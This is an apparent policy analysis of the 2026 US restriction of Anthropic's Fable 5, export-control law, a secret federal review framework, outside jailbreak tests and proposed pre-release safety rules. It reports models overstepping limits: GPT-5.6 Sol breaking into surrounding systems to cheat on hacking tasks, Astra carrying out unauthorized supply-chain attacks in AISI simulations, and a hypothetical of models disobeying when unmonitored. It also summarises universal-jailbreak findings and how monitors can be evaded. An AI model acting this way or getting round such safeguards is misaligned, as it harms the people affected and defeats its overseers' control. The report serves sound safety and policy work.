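Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It gave the same exploit task to at least eight other models, and all succeeded, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

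Anthropic's account changed slightly between June 12, when the company mentioned only that the model had identified vulnerabilities, and June 30, when it acknowledged the exploit code. But its comparison with other models is good evidence that what Amazon obtained from Fable 5 was not dangerous in itself.

The government had a better argument, based on what else the filters were holding back. An administration official told Axios that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass "the bar that Mythos set". Bypassing a weak model's filters gives an attacker little, but the same bypass could be disastrous if it also worked for the hardest tasks that Fable 5 can do. It is therefore reasonable to worry more about a flaw in Fable 5's filters than about the same flaw in another model's.

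OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, and an earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often. This partly answers *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), which argues that the ban achieved little because GPT-5.5 stayed available.

The government still needed evidence that Amazon's method, or something like it, could unlock the stronger abilities. Anthropic said the method could not. The company had set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who narrowly got past them would still be far from anything dangerous, and it believed Amazon had done only that. The government has published nothing that contradicts this.

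Fable 5 would have met the limits of both companies in the earlier example. Company A required that a model have no known general bypass, and Fable 5 had none. Company B required that finding one take a skilled team at least 200 hours, and testers had spent far longer without finding one. If officials were applying a rule on June 12, it was stricter than either company's and apparently ruled out even a narrow bypass in a model this capable. Anthropic argued that applying such a rule to the whole industry would stop all new releases by frontier developers, because every safeguard now in use has narrow bypasses.

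### What Anthropic changed

On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. He had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place", according to Tech Policy Press, but gave no criterion for "appropriate". Mythos 5, the version with fewer filters, came back first, presumably because officials trusted the people who would use it. In effect, the government was making its own safeguard claim, based on vetting users.

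Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks harmless requests from programmers more often. Anthropic also promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint work. Some of these promises continue older arrangements, and nobody has published a list of conditions, so outsiders can't tell which of them the government demanded.

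The 99% figure applies to one technique and doesn't show how long somebody would need to find a different bypass. If each attempt had a 1% chance of success, independent of the others, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Anthropic says that the rare answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker, which would make repeated attempts less useful. As far as the public record shows, the government settled for a repair of the known flaw and a promise of closer cooperation.

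Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*. He didn't say what standard the model had to meet. Anthropic reported that researchers at the American testing center had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own specialists thought highly of safeguards that other officials had treated as a national security problem. Both judgments could be right, since strong safeguards might still be too weak for an exceptionally dangerous model, but that depends on how much risk is acceptable, which nobody has stated.

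Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was "based on our evaluation of the risks" rather than on a phone call. He referred questions about the analysis to the testing center, which has not published any analysis. He also said that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

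Anthropic conceded that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a scale that would rate each one on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort an attacker needs to make use of it;
- how easily other people could find it.

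Amazon's bypass would score low on the first of these, based on Anthropic's evidence. With a scale like this, the two sides would have had something specific to argue about on June 12. But it only ranks jailbreaks, and somebody would still have to decide which score justifies taking a model off the market.

### OpenAI's limited release of GPT-5.6

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. On June 26, OpenAI released the model to around 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

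OpenAI described this as voluntary (Fortune, 2026), but it objected to the process becoming routine. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited launch "bad news" and that the company's announcement said such a process shouldn't become "the long-term default". On July 8, the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, according to an Axios report quoted in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

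Nobody had publicly claimed that GPT-5.6 had a broken safeguard. Officials cited security concerns, but there is no public account of what they tested during those 12 days or what result would have led them to refuse.

### Whether using a model counts as exporting it

Commerce sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which it can use to tell a single company privately that it needs a license for certain exports. Commerce often uses these letters to restrict chip sales to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* found this type of letter familiar but the breadth of this order unprecedented.

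Commerce cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation for cases where a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The regulation fits the order badly because the order applied to every foreign national, so a French hospital faced the same restriction as Chinese military intelligence. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military-intelligence uses it had in mind, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

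More fundamentally, it is unclear whether Anthropic exports anything when a foreigner uses its model, because the user only exchanges text with the model and the weights stay on the company's servers. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce's export bureau said that remote use of software isn't an export. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked the power to regulate it.

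Commerce might reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, so access eventually transfers the technology. Harvard Law Review doubts that this argument would succeed. The export rules don't treat giving a foreign national in the United States a finished program as handing over its source code, even though people can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from the program.

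Rozenshtein was more sympathetic and called the government's authority "plausible". Export law covers information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools, so a model's answers might be covered if they helped somebody build one. On this theory, a ban on all foreign access would make sense only if Anthropic's filters couldn't reliably block the dangerous answers. The legal dispute then depends on how good the safeguards were, and the government has published no evidence on that.

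Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the order. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may make the case moot. If so, the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

Export law is also poorly suited to the danger. Fable 5 was shut down for everyone only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A company that checked passports could have kept serving Americans, including criminals. The rules also exempt widely published software, so they might give the government no power over a model whose weights anyone can download, even though such a release can't be reversed.

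### The framework that the White House won't publish

The White House announced on August 3 that the voluntary framework was complete and described it to invited companies the next day. It has not published the document, so outsiders know about it mostly from people who were briefed. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps private) with "state-of-the-art" capabilities that pose a "national security risk", but does not clearly define either term. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) described the tests as cybersecurity assessments. People outside the briefings cannot tell whether "national security risk" also includes help with biological weapons.

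During a review of up to 30 days, the model would be kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs, and the developer's own employees would have limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, noted that many earlier proposals had overlooked companies' internal use of unreleased models. Officials from several agencies would conduct the review, and they want models that are nearly ready for launch. That lets them test the actual safeguards instead of prototypes, but it leaves the developer little time to fix what they find. The 30-day limit is reasonable, since it is about the same as the 20 business days in the EU Code.

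The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. The exclusion covers the models whose safeguards users can most easily remove, including the Chinese models that worry the US government, although Chinese companies were unlikely to volunteer anyway. Some American developers of open models also dislike the exclusion, because customers may prefer closed models that the government seems to have approved.

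The government has good reason to classify the hacking test itself. If the test were public, developers could train their models to get a particular result, and foreign governments could learn what American officials fear. That reason doesn't apply to the procedure, such as who makes the decision, whether safeguards count in a model's favor and what happens after a bad result. A White House official practically admitted this in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), saying that the administration doesn't necessarily publicize information just because it is unclassified.

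Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework. Companies that weren't briefed may not volunteer, because they know too little about it, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages in September, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed very little. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the White House's cyber office later declined to produce key documents despite an agreement with the group. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) still couldn't establish which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Britain had lost and regained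 access to American models that autumn without anyone publishing the rule.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

The Center for American Progress argues that the June order, the restriction of GPT-5.6 and the secret framework together amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. Some free-market critics agree, including Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who called it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Statements by officials support this view. One told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the executive order.

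In the government's favor, the executive order doesn't require anyone to submit a model and sets no penalty for declining. OpenAI received a request rather than an order. The think tank also goes too far when it says the action against Anthropic contradicted the executive order. The disclaimer states only that one section of the order doesn't authorize licensing, and another section preserves departments' powers under other laws. These limits also mean that the disclaimer gives developers little protection.

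A company with a model as capable as Mythos could lawfully ignore the framework and release the model, but it would risk a letter shutting the model down within hours, for reasons it might not learn. Few companies would take that risk, so the review is close to compulsory for companies with such models. It is voluntary in practice for developers of weaker or open models, mainly because the government isn't asking to see their models.

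In some ways, the arrangement is worse for developers than a license. A licensing authority would normally publish its criteria, give reasons and allow appeals, and a company could rely on a license once it had one. Anthropic had announced its plans and let the government test its safeguards, but it still had to withdraw both models three days after launch. Commerce acted within a day of Amazon's call. The European Commission can also act fast in an emergency, but only with prima facie evidence that the developer has broken a rule. Under New York's abandoned ban, a judge would have decided whether the risk was unreasonable.

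Without a published standard, outsiders also can't tell whether officials acted out of concern for safety or hostility to the company. The Defense Department had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February, the two were still in court over that designation, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. But the government restricted Anthropic's main rival two weeks later, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that another administration might have acted similarly against Mythos. A developer that now wants to release such a model can ask officials for a review but can't look up how strong its safeguards must be.

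## What outside tests have shown about developers' safeguards

Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards were strong, and the government published no measurements showing that they were weak. Outside tests of several companies' safeguards help show how far such statements can be trusted. A developer that relies on safeguards claims that they exist and cover the dangerous requests, that they hold up under attack, and that the remaining risk is acceptable. Testers have published a lot about attacks, less about coverage, and very little that would settle whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

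### How long experts take to break a safeguard

AISI has one of the longest public records of outside testing. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, summarized two years of that work. To test safeguards, AISI staff posed as attackers and looked for universal jailbreaks. They counted a jailbreak if it reliably produced forbidden answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. They found a universal jailbreak in every system they tested.

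AISI compared the safeguards of two leading models, which it didn't name, released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from the first model, using a weakness that was already public. An expert needed more than seven hours with the second model and had to invent a new method. AISI expects a novice would take far longer.

That roughly fortyfold increase is good evidence that developers can make safeguards much stronger, but it comes from only two models, and seven hours is still less than a working day.

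Developers also protect some subjects much better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks* (2025), Xander Davies of AISI reported that experts needed about five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse, compared with 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reported that models with published weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Even within a protected subject, AISI found that models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak. A company that calls its safeguards robust therefore needs to specify which requests they are robust against.

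Safeguards don't improve automatically as models become more capable. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attack. AISI thinks the effort and money a developer puts into its defenses matter most.

The number of hours an expert needs to break a safeguard may also become a less useful measure of its strength. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If attackers can automate the search for jailbreaks, they might need only some computing time to break a safeguard that would take an expert a day.

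### Tests of OpenAI's models in 2026

AISI needed six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious hacking request that OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

When AISI tested the safeguards on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released broadly in July, it had advantages that a real attacker lacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that AISI had the exact wording of the company's policies, could read the reasoning of the model that screens conversations, and saw immediately how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. After AISI reported jailbreaks, OpenAI strengthened the system and AISI tested it again. In every round, AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking requests, often within hours.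 OpenAI worked to fix the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

These results undermine one of OpenAI's arguments for the safeguards. The company reasons that serious hacking takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with a model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will make slow and expensive progress. But some of AISI's jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them, so an attacker who had one wouldn't need a new jailbreak at each step. The jailbroken model also seemed to keep its full ability.

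Four private organizations also tested GPT-5.6 for more than a month, beginning on June 3. They had similar access and looked for attacks that produced forbidden answers on several examples. OpenAI reports that it dealt with all their findings before launch.

OpenAI's own automated search for attacks used computing equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on an A100 chip. With blocking switched off, the model solved 83.0% of a set of hacking tasks under the best attack, almost the same as its normal 83.6%. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of tasks at first and on none after OpenAI made changes. That last result covers only one known attack, and AISI was finding others during the same period.

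The results for GPT-6 Astra were more encouraging, as four private organizations tested its safeguards and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, an attack had to get the model to do something that OpenAI's policies are meant to block, without making the model much worse at the task. The testers could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of hours they spent, so it is hard to judge how strong this evidence is. OpenAI's own searches, which also used the model's private reasoning, did find new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and the company added protections against them.

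SecureBio tested whether Astra's safeguards covered the right biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable GPT-5.6 model. But it also allowed fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99% for Sol. About one in six of the requests SecureBio wanted refused got a substantive answer. Some of those answers may be fairly harmless, since SecureBio noted when it tested Sol that the answers a model gives to such requests vary in risk. Still, the result shows that a company can have a working filter and disagree with outside specialists about which requests it should refuse.

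Safeguards also have to stop a model from doing harm on its own initiative, and tests of Astra have given conflicting results on this. In tests based on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by breaking into surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. But on September 28, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which compromise software that other people rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The results could both be right, because a model can behave well in one kind of test and badly in another. OpenAI had already added a warning to its system card that observing no failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

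### What counts as breaking Anthropic's safeguards

After tests by its staff and outsiders, Anthropic concluded in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". In September, its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. This does not rule out less severe jailbreaks, and "critical" is a grade on a scale that Anthropic has been drafting with its partners.

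Whether a safeguard has failed can depend on how failure is defined. When a researcher claimed in June to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic answered that some of the outputs came from a different model and that the rest contained only general information from public sources, as Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek. Anthropic may well have been right that the outputs contained nothing dangerous, but a tester who counts every forbidden answer would still record a failure where a company that counts only dangerous answers would not.

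Anthropic has also paid members of the public to attack its safeguards. In its first bug bounty, which tested an early version of its classifiers, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten forbidden questions. That version refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In February 2025, Anthropic opened a more usable version to the public for about a week. Of 339 participants, four got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

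Those 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total, compared with AISI's seven, but they averaged only 11 hours each, and many were probably far less skilled than AISI's staff. A total of thousands of hours is therefore weak evidence that a safeguard would hold against one expert working for a month. The same caution applies to the thousands of hours that testers spent on Fable 5.

### The same attacks on four companies' models

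Results from separate tests are hard to compare because the testers had different skills, access and definitions of failure. FAR.AI dealt with this by running the same attacks on four leading models. It built a toolkit that automatically combines known jailbreaking techniques, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts about chemical, biological, cyber and similar threats. FAR.AI counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. It then estimated how much an attacker using the toolkit would have to spend to find a universal attack.

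FAR.AI reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the cost of breaking a model's safeguards differed more than a hundredfold between models. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its methods would cost more than $14,000. Breaking the safeguards on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300. For xAI's Grok 4.5, developing an attack that worked in every subject cost $58, and developing one for hacking alone cost $24. Some of the successful attacks used components that anyone could find online in about 15 minutes.

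FAR.AI reported a good result for GPT-5.6 Sol, while AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round, probably because they simulated different attackers. FAR.AI's main figures are for an attacker who puts in little effort and relies on the toolkit, and FAR.AI deliberately held some attacks back. AISI used experts with inside information, and OpenAI was still changing the safeguards while they worked. Sol therefore appears to resist people who reuse known attacks much better than it resists specialists who can see how the defenses react.

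Neither test directly measures what skilled attackers without inside information can do, though they may be the most worrying kind. FAR.AI has some evidence that skill matters, because expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models.

FAR.AI also argues that companies could fix every weakness it found, because other developers already defend against the same known types of attack. If so, companies with weak safeguards can't blame the limits of the technology. FAR.AI warns against concluding that a model is secure because it passes the tests.

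### Why developers choose their own testers

FAR.AI chose the attacks and the pass mark for its leaderboard. In most of the other tests, the developer chose the testers, set the terms of access and published the results. AISI acknowledged in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that, until its December 2025 report, it had shared its findings mainly within government and with companies. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Fable 5.1 in-house, though it says outside testers' findings contribute to its launch decisions.

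Developers have sensible reasons for being selective about outside testers. OpenAI prefers testers who have worked on several of its launches because they already know its policies and can build on earlier attacks. Good testing can also require access that a company can't safely give to anyone who asks. For AISI's work on biological safeguards in 2025, OpenAI supplied unreleased prototypes and models with some protections removed, and it switched off individual defenses so that the testers could examine the rest.

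Inside knowledge also speeds up the search for ways around safeguards, as Anthropic found when it worked with government testers, so AISI's times are not fair estimates of how long a criminal would need.

A developer can pick testers who are easy to satisfy, or give them too little time. OpenAI published AISI's unflattering findings about GPT-5.6 in its system card, but readers usually can't tell whether a company has left out a test with worse results.

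Even a well-chosen tester can use the wrong attacks. In November 2026, AISI published a case study on tests of monitors, the systems that watch a model for misbehavior. It found that the choice of attack strategy can make a test misleading and undermine claims that a monitor is reliable. A developer could honestly report a high score that is due more to weak attacks than to a strong monitor.

### What reviews of safety documents add

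Some independent reviewers examine what companies write about their safeguards instead of attacking the safeguards. Such a review can reveal that a promised safeguard is missing. The Midas Project based its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on a comparison of OpenAI's safety framework with the release, which required no access to the model's internal workings. A review can also show whether a company has disclosed enough for others to check its statements. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research center Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. It assesses how transparent and verifiable the cards are, without testing the models.

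Good paperwork doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+ for risk assessment in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, yet in FAR.AI's tests, testers broke Google's model cheaply while Anthropic's and OpenAI's models withstood the attacks. The grades were of some use, since xAI got the lowest of the four and its model was also the cheapest to break. But the grades alone would have given a regulator no reason to worry more about Google's filters than about Anthropic's.

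### From a broken safeguard to an acceptable risk

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and declared that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks, even though AISI expected more jailbreaks. These positions are compatible because OpenAI argues that an attacker has to complete a long chain of steps, and that some layer of the safeguards will probably stop them before they finish. In OpenAI's own difficult tests, the monitoring system flagged 80.6% of the high-risk hacking cases and 94.8% of the biological ones.

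The strength of that argument depends on whether the layers fail independently. If the monitor had a 19.4% chance of missing each dangerous hacking exchange, regardless of what it had missed before, somebody who needed five such exchanges would get all five past it only about 0.03% of the time. But a universal jailbreak makes the misses happen together. If it reliably gets exchanges past the monitor, the attacker's chance of completing all five is far higher than 0.03%.

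OpenAI's leadership decided that the risk was low enough, on the advice of an internal safety group that had a confidential report on the safeguards. The public got a summary without the details that might help attackers.

The attack results don't measure the remaining risk. AISI cautions that its safeguard tests don't capture whether a model's answers are correct or whether a novice could use them, so a model that answers may not be dangerous. The risk also depends on other companies' models. FAR.AI points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try another, so a very strong safeguard on Fable 5 helps less if a model with weaker safeguards can do the same job. AISI sees the main benefit of strong safeguards as giving governments and defenders time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available.

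The hypothetical model whose safeguards lasted 40 hours would compare well with AISI's published times, although testers with different access might have needed more or less time. To estimate the risk, the developer would also need to know how quickly it catches people who attack its filters. If monitoring had a 5% chance of catching an attacker in each hour, about 13% of attackers would go undetected for the full 40 hours. If the chance were 1%, about 67% would. Attackers who spread their attempts over several accounts might evade detection more often. Even if the developer could establish the 13% figure, somebody would have to decide whether it was low enough, given how many people might try and how much harm the model could help them do.

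## Proposals to require proof of acceptable risk before release

Outside testers can measure how long a safeguard lasts, but somebody still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable. Some researchers want a regulator to set that limit and keep a model off the market until its developer shows the risk is below it. Members of Congress proposed several laws in 2025 and 2026 that would move the United States in this direction, but the main published bills stop well short of requiring such proof.

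### Affirmative safety

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues argued in *Affirmative safety* (2024) that a developer should have to make a positive case that each major risk is below a limit set by a regulator, rather than just report that it found no clear evidence of danger. Their example limits were 1 in 100,000 for a major global security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons and 1 in 1,000 for a severe economic shock.

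A real rule would need to specify a time period, which these limits lack, and whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If it applied to each model, and companies released 50 such models a year, their combined risk could approach 1 in 2,000.

The evidence could come from a model's behavior, its internal workings or the way the developer trained it. For example, testers might give the developer 100 models that behave identically on a set of inputs, some of which would disobey when given signs that they were unmonitored. The developer would have to identify those models by examining their internals. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that in 2024 no such technique was good enough to strengthen a safety argument meaningfully. They would also let regulators consider a company's security, safety culture and emergency plans. The approach borrows from industries such as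 nuclear power, where US applicants must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years.

Requiring developers to prove that a model is safe enough would give them a reason to test it thoroughly, because better tests would get it to market sooner. When a regulator instead has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer has little reason to test hard, because every weakness it finds helps the regulator. The burden of proof therefore affects who pays to reduce uncertainty about the model's risks.

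A record without accidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman on the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986 after hot gas burned through a seal. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, all of which returned safely. Feynman argued that those returns did not guarantee the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage. Similarly, a developer may have fixed every known jailbreak before anyone misused one, but that does not guarantee it will fix the next one in time.

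A common limit would also remove the advantage that SB 53 gives to companies that promise less. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) points out that the law would even let a company publish a framework amounting to "we do essentially nothing to assess or mitigate these risks".

### Mandatory safety cases

A safety case is the natural form for this kind of proof. For the example model, the main claim would be that its risk of contributing to a mass-casualty attack is below the regulator's limit. A reviewer would look for the weakest supporting claim, which here is probably the one about the filters, because outside testers bypassed them in 40 hours.

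The EU Code's Model Report already contains most parts of a safety case, but the developer chooses the risk limit and doesn't need anyone else to accept its argument. A mandatory safety case could add a limit set by someone else and a reviewer who can reject the argument. Britain adopted this kind of rule for offshore oil and gas after an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, barring operators from running a platform until the regulator had accepted its safety case.

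### What the proposals in Congress would require

The American proposals differ a lot in what they would ask of developers:

| Proposal | Developer's duty | Limit on risk | Who could stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley bill, September 2025 | Take part in government testing before release | None | Nobody, if the developer cooperates |
| Warner bill, July 2026 | Give the government the model 21 days before release | None | Nobody, if the developer gives access on time |
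| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Hire a licensed assessor for regular reviews | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Commerce secretary, in an emergency |
| Senate talks, September 2026 | Prove "reasonable" precautions on request | "Reasonable", not yet defined | The government, subject to a court challenge |

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a testing program in the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model, and supply the code, training data or weights on request. Anyone who broke these rules would pay at least $1 million a day. The testers would use attacks at least as strong as those expected from real jailbreakers and give the developer a formal report.

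The bill sets no standard that a model must meet, so a company could lawfully release its model even after a terrible report. The department could perhaps delay a release by repeatedly asking for more material, but that would be a crude substitute for the power to refuse it. Within 360 days, the department would have to recommend permanent rules to Congress, including licensing requirements. As of June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 2938* still listed referral to a committee as the bill's latest action.

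Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. It would cover any model that performs very well at tasks posing a serious national security or public safety risk, or that somebody could modify to do so, which means a company couldn't avoid giving access by adding filters. But the NSA would offer only voluntary guidance on what it found. The law firm King & Spalding called this a "mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access*.

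Warner's bill sets a minimum fine of $100,000 a day, but a company that skipped the checkpoint would get seven days' notice before the attorney general took action. The company could avoid the fine by withdrawing the model and giving the NSA access. A company might therefore release a model without notifying the government, keep it on sale until the government complained, and pay no fine.

Representative Jay Obernolte's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is unusual because it defines acceptable risk. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Assessors licensed by the Commerce Department would judge at least every six months whether companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years meet this standard. The companies would have to respond to any recommended fixes,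 but they could release a model without a favorable assessment, and the bill has no direct penalty for failing one.

The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. If the developer asked for a hearing, the secretary would bear the burden of showing that adequate evidence supports the order.

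*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, concludes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events, though the bill's wording may let it act in more cases. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of disaster. The secretary might therefore argue that weak filters on a very capable model present such a risk today, even if nobody is about to attack. The bill would make this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so it would probably rule out another order like the one against Anthropic in June.

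Senate negotiations between the majority leader, John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar came closest to requiring proof of acceptable risk. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that companies would have to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and that the government could block certain models it judged unsafe. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by Ya Libnan, reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps.

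The senators had not published the text of their proposal by mid-September, and Reuters couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. President Trump suggested at the time that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules for AI, because the government already had enough power.

Two later appeals asked for more. On September 16, a coalition urged the Senate in a letter published by ARI (2026) to let the government, not companies, set binding safety standards and to require independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell set out six principles, including mandatory standards and continuous independent testing (Stiffler, 2026, *Sen. Maria Cantwell outlines six-point plan to regulate frontier AI*).

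### A demonstration for the example model

Suppose that a regulator did require proof, and that its limit for biological misuse was an average of 5 deaths per model per year. The developer of the example model could estimate the expected harm by multiplying four numbers:

*expected harm per year = attempts × chance of bypass × chance that the help leads to an attack × harm per attack*

In a hypothetical example, 200 people a year seriously try to get the model's help with a biological weapon, and 1% of them get past all the safeguards. For each person who does, there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the help leads to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. Such an attack kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 200 × 0.01 × 0.0001 × 10,000, or 2 deaths a year, so the model passes.

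The developer would have trouble defending the 1%, since testers got past its filters in a working week. The result depends heavily on that number:

| Chance of bypass | Expected deaths per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | Pass |
| 2.5% | 5 | Exactly at the limit |
| 5% | 10 | Fail |
| 80% chance that it is 1%, 20% chance that it is 10% | 5.6 | Fail |

In the last row, the developer still thinks 1% is by far the most likely figure, and a regulator that looked only at that figure would approve the model. The model fails because the less likely figure is so much worse.

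The chance of bypass can also change suddenly. In an earlier example, a user published a bypass that took Company A four days to fix. If 90% of attempts succeeded during those four days and 1% during the rest of the year, the average would be about 2%, and the expected harm about 4 deaths. With two such episodes in a year, the average would be nearly 3%, and the model would exceed the limit. The real averages could be higher, because attackers would probably rush to use a bypass while it worked. A company that repairs its filters within hours could therefore stay under the limit, while a slower company with the same filters would exceed it.

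How a risk limit is defined matters as much as the risk estimate. With a 1% chance of bypass, the chance of an attack is 1 in 5,000 a year. That is 20 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for biological weapons, if their limit applies to each model each year.

Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the same model would probably pass easily. Even if every attempt got past the safeguards, the expected harm would be 200 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, that harm comes to $2 billion a year, and a leading model's benefits could be worth far more. An assessor could reasonably give extra weight to a disaster that kills thousands at once, but this model might pass a plain comparison of average harms and benefits with no filters at all. The people who face the risk also don't always get the benefits.

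### What a clean test record can prove

To show that the chance of bypass is below 2.5%, the developer could repair its filters, hire people to attack them and count the successes. Suppose that all *n* attacks fail. If the attacks are independent and the true chance of bypass is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of *p* that would make the result less than 5% likely. The highest remaining value is the 95% upper bound, which solves (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 and is about 3/*n* when *n* is large.

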